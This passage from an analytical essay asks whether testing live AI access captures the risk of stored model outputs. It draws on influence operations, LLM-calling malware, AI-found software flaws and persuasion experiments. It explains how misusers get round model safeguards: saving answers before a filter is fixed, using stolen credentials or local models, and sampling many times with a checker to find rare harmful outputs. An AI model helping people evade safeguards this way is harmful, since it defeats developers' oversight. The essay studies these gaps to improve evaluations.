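Articles spread differently from comments. In the No Bell operation, a user who was probably in Russia generated long articles about African politics, and news sites in Africa published them. Many appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with that byline but no credible evidence that Godsin exists. The operation's Facebook pages had few followers, and it was rated Category Four because news sites published its articles.

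Replies to real people are harder to prepare in advance, because the operator first has to know what the person wrote. The August report describes operators who promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts, with posts they could have written at any time. They also generated replies to Substack users on a range of subjects, usually with a request to follow the institute. An operator could write that request once and reuse it, but would have to call the model after a user's post appeared to generate a reply that engages with it.

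Some comments look like replies but don't respond to anything in the post, so they can be written weeks in advance. After Rolling Stone's Argentinian edition published an article about an alleged cult leader, for example, the Trolling Stone operators complained about it under the magazine's posts about music. The mismatch is easy to notice, and one of these comments got the reply "eh????".

The February report also describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that combined prepared and live text. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating service. People who clicked on the advertisements reached a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, and later talked to human scammers who used ChatGPT to write and translate their messages. Judging by what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, they may have been dealing with hundreds of people at a time and taking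 thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify those figures. If the figures are roughly right, this scam, which relied on live use for everything after the advertisements, did more obvious damage to individuals than any of the five influence operations.

The evidence that a model wrote these texts is strong, because OpenAI could see the prompts and match the outputs to public posts. The evidence about their effects is much weaker, because views and followers don't show whether anybody changed their mind. Measuring that requires persuasion experiments. OpenAI can also report only the operations it caught and the posts it matched. Google Threat Intelligence Group's February 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes similar requests for articles and other material, but Google had not found the resulting content in public.

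It is also unclear how much the operators needed a model. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the Burke Institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. In another case from the February report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and it refused. The user later asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

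### Programs that call a model and programs that do not

By reading a malware program, an analyst can often tell whether it uses a language model as it runs (live use) or relies on model output prepared in advance (compiled use). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) lists four malware families that use a language model as they run. Google classed PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTLOCK as experimental, and had observed PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT in real operations.

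PROMPTSTEAL is malware that collects documents and information about the computer it runs on. Google attributes its use against Ukraine to APT28, a group backed by the Russian government. This was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. PROMPTSTEAL contains a request for the commands it will run, rather than the commands themselves, as ordinary malware does. It sends the request to a model on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, probably using stolen access credentials.

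This design depends on continued access to the model. The program can't get its commands if the computer is offline, if the provider blocks the credentials or withdraws the model, or if the model refuses. Every run also sends a request that the provider can record. A finished program already contains its commands, so none of this affects it. Banning the account that produced it may prevent an improved version, but existing copies still work.

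Cutting off access to a model does not always stop malware that calls it, either. QUIETVAULT uses AI tools that it finds on the victim's computer. If attackers run a model on their own hardware, no outside provider can block it. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes PROMPTSPY, Android malware whose operators can replace its access credentials remotely. Google disabled the accounts and other resources connected with PROMPTSPY and found no apps containing it in Google's official store.

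These programs also differ in how much they benefit from querying a model while they run. PROMPTSTEAL sends fixed requests, so commands written in advance could probably have worked about as well. PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and uses the reply to decide where to tap. Screens vary from phone to phone and from moment to moment, so a store of prepared replies would need far more entries to cover them. HONESTCUE, which Google described in February 2026, uses Gemini to write part of its code each time it runs. Google suspects that one person or a small group made it to test the idea.

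The May edition also contains the clearest example of a finished harmful program. A criminal group had an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw, for a popular administration tool. The tool's makers did not know about the flaw. Google has high confidence that the criminals used a model, which it doesn't believe was Gemini, to help find the flaw and write the exploit. Its evidence is the code's textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and invented severity score. The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google worked with the tool's maker to disrupt the plan and believes it may have prevented any use. The exploit works only for somebody who already has a valid username and password, so the criminals still needed a way to get those.

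Other finished malware has reached its targets with less help from AI. Google found two programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, in attacks on Ukrainian organisations by groups linked to Russia. In both, a language model had apparently written filler code unrelated to the program's purpose. The programs run without a model, but their use in real attacks is weak evidence of how much harm the model added.

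APT45, a North Korean group, has the closest thing to a large store of harmful outputs in Google's reports. It sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Google judges that this gave the group a collection of exploits that would be impractical to manage without AI. Google does not connect the collection to a particular attack, so its effect is unknown.

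More recent evidence concerns attackers using models live. Google Threat Intelligence Group's update of 16 November 2026 describes attackers moving from simple prompts to teams of AI agents. Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that Google found a server running exploit_agent, a system connected to several models. When a software maker publishes a patch, the system looks for the flaw the patch repairs, writes an exploit and runs it with no human involved. The server also held data stolen from victims, although that alone doesn't prove exploit_agent stole it.

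The exploits that such a system writes are finished programs, which somebody could save and run later without any model. But Markovic also reports that defenders now face many AI-written exploits that do not work, although their authors claim they do. Someone who collects these programs without testing them may have a large collection that is nearly useless. The fact that APT45 checks its exploits is therefore more worrying than the number of its prompts.

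### Software flaws before and after a patch

An attacker can use a description of a software flaw until someone fixes the flaw. The largest public record of flaws found by a model comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. The project gives selected companies and open-source developers access to a Mythos model to find weaknesses in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source maintainers and keeps a public ledger of those reports. Although the ledger records disclosure rather than misuse, it gives an idea of how large a store of such findings can become and how long the findings stay useful.

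Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has reviewed the ledger several times. The table compares the September counts in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) with the November counts in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026). The November figure for flaws reported to maintainers comes from *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), which covers the same review.

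| Findings | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| In the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

In two months, the number of reported flaws waiting for a fix more than doubled, while the number of fixes rose by 15. Each of the 4,866 outstanding reports describes a suspected weakness that may still exist in software people use, and a person could read these reports without a Mythos model.

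The number of findings that are real flaws is disputed. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidates as of October, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000. Anthropic says the bottleneck is how many findings its people can check, a limit that also applies to a large boiler guide. It claims 94.2% of its findings are true, a figure VulnCheck questions. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service.

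The count of fixes may also be too low. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis by a German AI news site, points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may find and fix flaws in their own products without an entry in the ledger. The 217 fixes are therefore a minimum for the whole project, but they are still the relevant figure for open-source software, where most of the recorded reports are waiting.

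Attackers have exploited two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws whose discovery is credited to Anthropic. They may not have learned about either one from Anthropic, since others can find the same flaw independently, and a public notice or patch can also reveal it. A flaw can still be harmful after a patch exists, because every user has to install the patch and exploit_agent starts from newly published patches. A stored flaw therefore loses its value gradually, as more people update their software.

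### A single mathematical result

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, which referred to the discoveries in an announcement on 2 December. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods, and *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) also describes restrictions on access to the research. As with Glasswing, this is disclosure, not misuse, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

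The danger here lies almost entirely in the output. The public cannot use the models that found the weaknesses, so refusal training and filters on public products do nothing to contain those weaknesses. The companies have to protect the description of the method, which could be very short, although using it might take expertise or a great deal of computing.

Fixing these weaknesses also takes longer than a software patch because they lie in the underlying mathematics, so users have to switch to standards that rely on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own switch to take several years but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. If the weaknesses affect encryption, messages recorded before the switch could remain exposed after it.

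Secrecy gives other organisations time to switch, but it may not last. Anthropic and OpenAI made such discoveries separately, and they note in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". A developer elsewhere could make the same discovery with its own model, whatever the two companies do with their notes.

### A list of molecules

In a much-cited paper, *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) produced a list of toxic molecules as a warning. They took a model built to design medicines and had it look for toxicity instead of avoiding it. In less than six hours, it listed about 40,000 molecules, including some known chemical weapons, which suggests that its predictions were not arbitrary.

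Anyone who had the list could read it without the model. But the researchers did not make any of the 40,000 molecules or work out how somebody could make them, so they are untested predictions. The list only identifies molecules that might be toxic, and covers none of the many other questions involved in producing a weapon. An attacker may not even need the list, since some chemical weapons were already public knowledge. The study is good evidence of how fast a model can produce a store of outputs, but very little evidence of what an end user could do with them.

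### Why a serious case might be hard to find

In none of these cases has anyone measured severe harm from a store of outputs built to replace live access to a model. APT45's collection of exploits comes closest, but nobody has published evidence of the damage it did.

Such a case would be harder to recognise than live misuse. Malware that calls a model has to carry or receive its prompts, and an analyst who obtains a copy can often read them, whereas finished code contains no prompts. Google identified the criminals' exploit as AI-assisted from its comments and formatting. A careful programmer might have tidied these up for ordinary reasons. OpenAI could trace the propaganda because it had the original text and the operators posted it nearly unchanged in public. If an end user read a private document at home, OpenAI would have no public copy to match to the original.

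However, the attackers in Google's latest update are moving towards systems that call models throughout an attack. People who can get live access apparently find it worth having, even though each call may give a provider a chance to notice them. This is weaker evidence about people who cannot get access, and none of the published cases describes someone who turned to stored outputs because a model had refused them or a developer had banned them.

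## The argument that testing live access is enough

A sceptic would not be surprised that nobody has documented a severe case. Every stored output was once a live output, so if a model is safe to use live, its outputs should also be safe to use from storage, and evaluators only need to test the live model. The argument depends on five premises:

1. A store contains nothing that the live model could not produce.
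2. An end user does at least as well with the live model as with a prepared store.
3. Evaluators put at least as much effort as a preparer would into getting good answers from the model and selecting the best ones.
4. Whatever limits live use at the moment of harm also limits compiled use.
5. Live use and compiled use reach the same number of people.

If all five are true, people can do no more harm with the model's stored outputs than they can with the live model.

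### Rare answers

The premise that a store contains nothing new is true almost by definition if the preparer only saves what the model writes. A preparer who corrects the answers adds their own knowledge, and one who uses several models can build a store that no single model could have written. But live users can also correct answers and compare models, so these exceptions matter mainly when the preparer knows more than the end user.

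A bigger difficulty is that a model can produce many outputs that never appear in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Suppose a model answers a very hard question correctly once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who tries 1,000 times has a 90% chance of never seeing the correct answer. A preparer who tries 100,000 times will get about ten correct answers, and has to recognise only one of them among the 99,990 wrong ones. Everyone with the store then has the answer, while a live user still has a one-in-10,000 chance at each attempt.

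Evaluators can partly make up for this by forecasting. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolate from the queries with the highest estimates to a much larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. These forecasts are coarse, but they are better than treating 900 failed attempts as proof that the model can't do something.

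### Asking a model or reading a file

The best reason to think that a live user does at least as well as someone with outputs prepared in advance is that the live user can prepare outputs too. They can ask the model for a complete boiler guide, check the guide, and then ask about anything it leaves out.

A live model can also respond to mistakes that nobody foresaw. If a householder misreads the pressure gauge, a stored guide gives advice based on the wrong reading. A live model might detect that the reading doesn't fit the other symptoms and prompt the householder to check it again. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) studied people using a photocopier with a computerised help system, and concluded that the machine's insensitivity to particular circumstances was a fundamental limitation. Suchman argues that plans are necessarily vague because people make them before they know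 what will happen. Suchman compares a European navigator, who tries to stay on a charted course, with navigators from Truk in the Pacific, who keep their objective in mind and respond to the wind, waves and stars as they go. A person with a store is in a similar position to the European navigator, and can't ask for a new plan when the stored one doesn't fit.

However, people often use live models badly. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name conditions that might be responsible. Some participants consulted one of three language models, and the rest used their usual methods at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9%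 of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and people without models did better.

Users and models both contributed to the failure. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. The models' responses included a relevant condition in roughly 66% to 73% of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answers.

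These models date from 2024, and users may get better questions from newer ones. No one in the experiment received a store of checked model answers, and a person with such a store would still have had to find the right entry. But the result shows that live access can be worse than no model, so evaluators can't assume that it is always at least as good as a store. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that in biology too, models working alone often outperformed the novices who used them.

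The argument that a user with live access could also build a store of outputs holds only if that user is as skilled as the person who prepared the original. When an expert prepares the store for a novice, it includes answers to questions the novice would not have thought to ask and leaves out errors the novice would not have noticed. Live access to the model does not give the novice these benefits.

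The sceptic can answer that the help then comes from the expert, who could have written a manual without any model. This is a good reply if writing the manual would have taken about as long as checking the model's answers, but checking can be much faster. Suppose a heating engineer needs an hour to write an entry and a minute to check one. If 40% of the model's answers are right, the engineer checks 2.5 on average to find a good one, and can prepare 24 entries in the time it would take to write one. The model's contribution is the difference between what the expert can prepare with it and without it.

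### The best of five answers

By selecting among several attempts, a preparer can make a store more accurate than the model's first answers. Suppose that one attempt at a question is right 40% of the time. The probability that at least one of five independent attempts is right is

1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92

and a perfect checker will always find it. If the store has 80% coverage, because the preparer foresaw four out of five of the questions that arise, it answers 0.80 × 0.92 = 74% of all questions correctly. That is much better than a live user who takes the model's first answer and is right 40% of the time. It is worse than a live user who gets 80% right, perhaps by asking again and testing the answers.

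Real checkers accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calculates how often someone ends up with a right answer after generating N answers and choosing at random among those that the checker accepts:

S = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Here a is the probability that an attempt is right and the checker accepts it, and s is the probability that the checker accepts an attempt, whether right or wrong. The table applies this formula to the same example. Its first three columns of figures cover only questions that the preparer foresaw.

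| Checker | Right after five attempts | Wrong after five attempts | Right with unlimited attempts | Right overall with 80% coverage and five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 92% | 0% | 100% | 74% |
| Accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones | 72% | 24% | 75% | 58% |
| Accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones | 54% | 45% | 55% | 43% |
| None, so the preparer keeps the first answer | 40% | 60% | 40% | 32% |

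With the checker that accepts half of all wrong answers, the store is barely better than a live user's first attempts. It also contains wrong answers to 45% of the questions the preparer foresaw, and the end user may have no way to tell which answers are wrong.

More attempts can't make up for a poor checker. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed a standard set of tests, then ran stricter tests on the programs that passed. When they penalized each faulty program that had passed the standard tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. Adding more checkers of the same kind may not help much either. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges.

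The calculation is also optimistic because it treats every question as equally hard. One small model in Iyengar's data solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Whether evaluators match the preparer depends on how they count attempts. For the model in the example, scoring one attempt per question would give 40%, which underestimates most of these stores, while counting a question as solved if any of five attempts is right would give 92%, more than any store in the table achieves overall. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), some developers already report results from five attempts in their tests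 for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. It also summarises the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which requires signatories' elicitation to match the capabilities of potential misusers. Evaluators who use question sets also have an answer key, a nearly perfect checker that most preparers lack.

Five attempts may be far too few to get a right answer to a hard question. If one attempt in fifty is right, five attempts produce a right answer 10% of the time and 200 attempts do so 98% of the time. But the preparer benefits from extra attempts only with a very good checker. If a checker accepted 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, only 8% of the answers it accepted would be right, however many attempts the preparer made. Evaluators are therefore most likely to underestimate a store of prepared answers when checking is quick and reliable, as it often is for software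 that somebody can run. They are less likely to do so when checking an answer takes days of physical work.

Evaluators sometimes give models far too few tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens than published evaluations usually allow. This raised scores by about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. It raised scores by about one point or less on two software engineering tests and a medical one. On a set of cybersecurity challenges, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

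In the same experiments, letting models submit further answers on Humanity's Last Exam raised their scores by 25.2 points when they were told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they were not. Models got credit in both cases if any of their answers was right, so even the 9.3-point gain depends on somebody being able to pick out the right one afterwards.

It also matters who prepares the outputs. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, and note that evaluators may have advantages such as a version of the model without safety training, but they doubt that evaluators can match a state. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks, gives a possible reason, which is that a state may own a private database of software flaws that evaluators have never seen. The template proposes setting capability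 thresholds conservatively, so that developers act before a model reaches the dangerous level. The UK's AI Security Institute also uses elicitation experiments to model particular threat actors, which could help evaluators judge how far below the dangerous level to set the thresholds.

The margin also depends on how sensitive the tests are. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) defines the result of an evaluation as the highest level of danger that any test detects, which can be below the true level but never above it. In the simplest version of the paper's model, halving the sensitivity of the tests doubles the expected gap between the result and the true level.

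### Limits that apply only to the model

Some limits affect live and compiled use equally, such as a person's lack of the tools, materials, money or manual skill for a task. Stronger defences, such as faster software patching, also work regardless of where an attacker got the information. Shah and colleagues list stronger societal defences among their measures against misuse.

Most of the other measures developers use control access to the model. Developers train it to refuse, monitor what people ask, and restrict dangerous capabilities to vetted users. The sceptic can point out that someone preparing outputs in advance has to get past all of these too. Safeguards therefore reduce the harm that stored outputs can cause, but only if they work before that person saves the answers.

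If a filter fails in March and the developer repairs it in April, a live user who asks in June gets a refusal, but an end user who has the answers from March doesn't need to ask. Banning the preparer or withdrawing the model doesn't affect the copies of those answers either. A single failure can also reach more people in compiled use, because everyone who receives the store can get the same answer, not just the user who asked.

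### How many people the answers reach

If anyone can sign up to use a model, a store of its outputs may not reach many more people than the model does. The store adds people who have no internet connection, people the developer has banned, and people who wouldn't know what to ask. Many stores would reach far fewer people, because the groups that made them keep them private.

Live and compiled use can reach very different numbers of people when a developer restricts a model. The public cannot use the models that found the cryptographic weaknesses, but anyone could read the findings if they leaked. In a harmless example, AlphaMissense's predictions are public but its weights are not. The premise that live and compiled use reach the same number of people is therefore usually false for a restricted model once somebody publishes the store.

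But the number of people who read a store of prepared outputs is a poor guide to the harm it causes. Thousands of curious readers may do nothing with it, while one who already has the equipment and skill may need only a single missing answer. Evaluators would learn more by asking whether the store could reach someone who lacks only the model's help.

### Manuals that already exist

Even if several of the premises fail, the added risk may be small, because libraries and the internet already hold many collections of answers prepared in advance. A repair manual, for example, contains answers that an expert wrote and checked for readers the expert will never meet. Published textbooks and manuals also cover many subjects with dangerous uses. If a model's stored outputs only repeat this material, the end user gains little beyond convenience.

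Capability thresholds and uplift studies already take published manuals into account. Shah and colleagues set their thresholds relative to existing tools, which include those manuals. Zhang and colleagues compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet, so both groups could consult any manuals they found online. Any advantage the models gave is therefore over and above published material. But it could come from the chance to ask follow-up questions, which requires live access to a model, or from answers that somebody could save.

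The medical experiment by Bean and colleagues supports both sides of this argument. People who relied mostly on web searches and their own knowledge did better than people who talked to a model. This is evidence against the premise that live access is always at least as good as prepared material. The result also suggests that useful prepared material often already exists, in which case stored model outputs would add less.

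The comparison with manuals is weakest when the store contains something nobody has published, such as a software flaw that a model has just found. A preparer can also have a model write instructions for one person's exact equipment and circumstances, whereas a published manual has to suit many readers.

### Which safety claims the argument supports

Developers use evaluations to support two conclusions. One is that a model is not capable enough to add much danger, however people use it. The other is that people are unlikely to cause severe harm with the model under the conditions in which they can access it.

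The sceptic's argument is largely sound when the claim is that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes this as a claim that must still hold if the developer lifts every restriction and lets anyone download the model. Anyone with an unrestricted copy can generate and store as many outputs as they like, so good evidence for this claim is also evidence about stored outputs. To get that evidence, evaluators have to test the model without safeguards, give it a large budget, elicit its abilities skilfully, and be about as good as real users at thinking of harmful strategies. The main remaining worry is that someone preparing outputs could make far more attempts than the evaluators did and use a reliable checker to find the ones that succeed.

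A short trial with novices is much weaker evidence. Novices may do badly after a few hours with a model because they asked poor questions or ignored good answers. The trial does not test whether the same people would do much better with answers that an expert had spent months collecting and checking. They might, or they might not, since answers prepared in advance can't help them with unforeseen mistakes.

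The argument is also weak for claims that rest on safeguards, because refusals, monitoring and bans act on people who are using the model. Developers will probably have to rely on such claims more often. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that, once models cross capability thresholds, developers will have to argue that nobody will use those capabilities to cause unacceptable harm, rather than that the models lack them. When a model may have crossed such a threshold, as with Claude Mythos 5.1, its developer can no longer rule out dangerous stored outputs by arguing that the model couldn't produce them, and has to show that its safeguards stop people from collecting them.

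## Persuasion experiments comparing stored text with live conversation

Persuasion experiments can directly test the premise that a live model works at least as well as its stored outputs. Researchers can show one group a text that a model has already written, let another group talk to the model, and then compare the groups' opinions. In the largest such experiments, conversation changed opinions more, but a single short message had roughly 70% as much effect.

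In these cases, the end user is whoever posts or sends the text, and the reader is the person they want to influence. The reader has no task to finish, so a gap in the text doesn't stop them the way a missing entry stops a householder with a faulty boiler. This limits what persuasion experiments can show about technical tasks.

### One message or a conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated their agreement with three statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, before and after the experiment. In between, most talked to a model instructed to persuade them. These conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. In two of the experiments, some participants instead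 read a 200-word message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5.

Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 percentage points more than messages the model wrote, making the conversations 41% more persuasive. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. These figures imply that the messages moved opinions by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10.

A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained. That estimate covers only conversations, so it doesn't show whether the effect of a message fades faster.

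A newer experiment found a smaller and less certain advantage for conversation. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked 903 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and explain their reasons. GPT-5.2 then either discussed the theory with them, sent them a single message about it, or talked to them about something unrelated. Belief in the theory, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell by 14.6 points after the discussion, 11.8 after the message and 1.4 after the unrelated conversation. The message had an estimated 79% of the discussion's effect, with a 95% interval from 58% to 101%, so the discussion may have been no more effective than the message.

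However, GPT-5.2 wrote each message for someone who had just explained their reasons. Whoever prepares messages for strangers in advance doesn't know those reasons. The experiment is good evidence that one message can achieve most of a conversation's persuasive effect, but weaker evidence that a stored message can.

### Studies that found little or no difference

In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025), people in Israel answered five yes-or-no questions about policy, such as whether to tax food high in saturated fat. One group of 50 then read a paragraph by GPT-4 on each question, and another group of 50 discussed the questions with GPT-4 on Telegram. Afterwards, the readers changed 46 of their 250 answers (18.4%), and the people who talked to GPT-4 changed 48 of 250 (19.2%).

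This result is weak evidence that the two formats are equally persuasive. Havin and Kleinman counted any change of answer, including a change away from the view GPT-4 had argued for. They also had no group that answered twice without reading or discussing anything, and some people would probably have changed their answers anyway. The conversations contained little detail by design, because a second model condensed each of GPT-4's messages before sending it.

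*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes two other direct comparisons. Argyle and colleagues found that a six-turn chat changed attitudes to policy no more than one generic message did. Doudkin and colleagues compared chatbots with fixed statements for encouraging environmentally friendly habits, and found that neither changed what people reported doing.

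*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combines seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared models with human persuaders. It estimates how the gap in persuasiveness between models and humans changes between one-shot messages and interactive conversations. The gap differed by −0.048 standard deviations between the two formats, with a 95% interval from −0.200 to 0.101. This is not further evidence that text and conversation are equally persuasive, because a difference of zero could also occur if conversation made models and humans more persuasive by the same amount.

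The meta-analysis also had only twelve results. Its text lists eight as one-shot and four as interactive, while its table lists seven and five. When Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for the topic and the model, one-shot messages did worse relative to human persuaders, by 0.494 standard deviations. They warn that an analysis with so many factors and so few results may be fitting noise.

Nearly all of these experiments measured opinions, and the results may not carry over to actions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models talked to people in the UK about real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. But the approaches that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the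 best ways to raise support for a petition but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign it. Neither experiment included a group that read a fixed message, so the advantage of conversation over stored text could be larger, smaller or absent when the aim is to get people to act.

### What a conversation adds

A conversation is longer than a 200-word message and usually contains more facts, and the model can adapt to what the person says. Someone preparing a text in advance can make it longer and add facts, but can adapt it only to reactions they foresee. How much persuasiveness a stored text loses therefore depends on which of these differences makes conversation more persuasive.

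There is good evidence that the amount of information matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with elite competitive debaters. The models normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once. When the researchers limited them to about 51 words per reply and delayed each reply by about 92 seconds, to match the debaters, their effect on opinions fell by 4.2 percentage points. Conversations lasted about the same number of turns in both versions, so the unrestricted model wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation and the restricted one 330. The restricted model could still respond to everything people said, so the loss came from shorter replies, slower replies, or both.

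Facts seem to matter more than length. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4, Costello and colleagues told the model to be brief, which cut its side of the conversation from 1,226 words to 588 but removed only a third of its factual claims. Belief in conspiracy theories fell at least as much as in the full-length version. When they told the model to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments, belief fell by 3.8 points instead of 10.9. However, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, so brevity may have reduced the effect by a smaller amount.

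The number of factual claims probably doesn't explain the whole advantage of conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 percentage points. At that rate, GPT-4o's conversations would need about ten more claims than its written message to account for their 2.94-point advantage. The average conversation across all the models in the study contained only 5.6 claims, though GPT-4o may have made more. The rate comes from comparing conversations run under different instructions, so it may not apply to written messages.

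In the same experiments, giving the model personal information, such as a participant's starting opinion or political views, raised its persuasive effect by only 0.43 points on average. A stored message may therefore lose very little by not being tailored to its reader. Answering an objection that someone has just raised is a different kind of adaptation and could add more.

*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing stored and live text with the same information, but it is also the smallest of these experiments. GPT-4.1 wrote essays in advance about recycling and public transport, and a chatbot was given the same five arguments and five facts on each topic. Of the 14 people who used the chatbot, 11 said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 4 of the 14 who read an essay. In each group, 4 people said they had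 become more likely to act. The difference in how important people found the topic suggests that conversation adds something beyond facts, but 28 people are too few to say how much, and the two groups could spend different amounts of time on the material.

A larger experiment could separate these explanations by including the following conditions.

| Condition | Amount of information | Fits the person's own reasons | Answers objections |
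|---|---|---|---|
| Stored message of 200 words | Small | No | No |
| Stored text as long as a conversation | Large | No | Only common ones |
| Stored replies chosen by topic | Large | If the store covers them | If the store covers them |
| Live conversation with the same facts and length as the long text | Large | Yes | Yes |

If the long stored text persuaded people as well as the matched live conversation, the advantage of conversation would come from the amount of information, and someone preparing text in advance could reproduce it. If the live conversation did better, the results for the stored replies would show how much of the remaining advantage could be recovered by anticipating what people say. Those results would depend on which arguments the replies covered. A store might contain good replies to the usual arguments about the moon landings but none about a conspiracy theory that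 few people believe.

The debaters provide some evidence about how people can use a model's outputs once the model is gone. After losing to the models, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions practising against the model that had beaten them and reading what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then argued with new people without its help. They used 54% more factual claims, but their effect on opinions rose by only 1.0 percentage point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. However, they had only studied the model's replies and did not have them to hand, so they still had to write every message themselves. Someone who could paste in a stored reply would avoid much of that delay.

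A preparer can also choose the best of several messages, but it is unclear how much this helps. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment by Bai and colleagues in which people picked the most persuasive of a model's drafts, and the chosen drafts did no better than unselected ones. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, a second model chose the most promising of at least twelve possible replies at each turn, which raised the effect of two openly available models by 2.32 percentage points. The average gain was 0.63 points for models that companies had already trained extensively.

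### How reach can outweigh a smaller effect

An evaluator who tests only conversation may overstate how much one stored message persuades one reader. The overstatement would be 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. But someone with a persuasive message can show it to more people at almost no cost, while each conversation needs a running model and a person willing to talk to it.

A simple estimate of the total change in opinion is

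T = N × r × e

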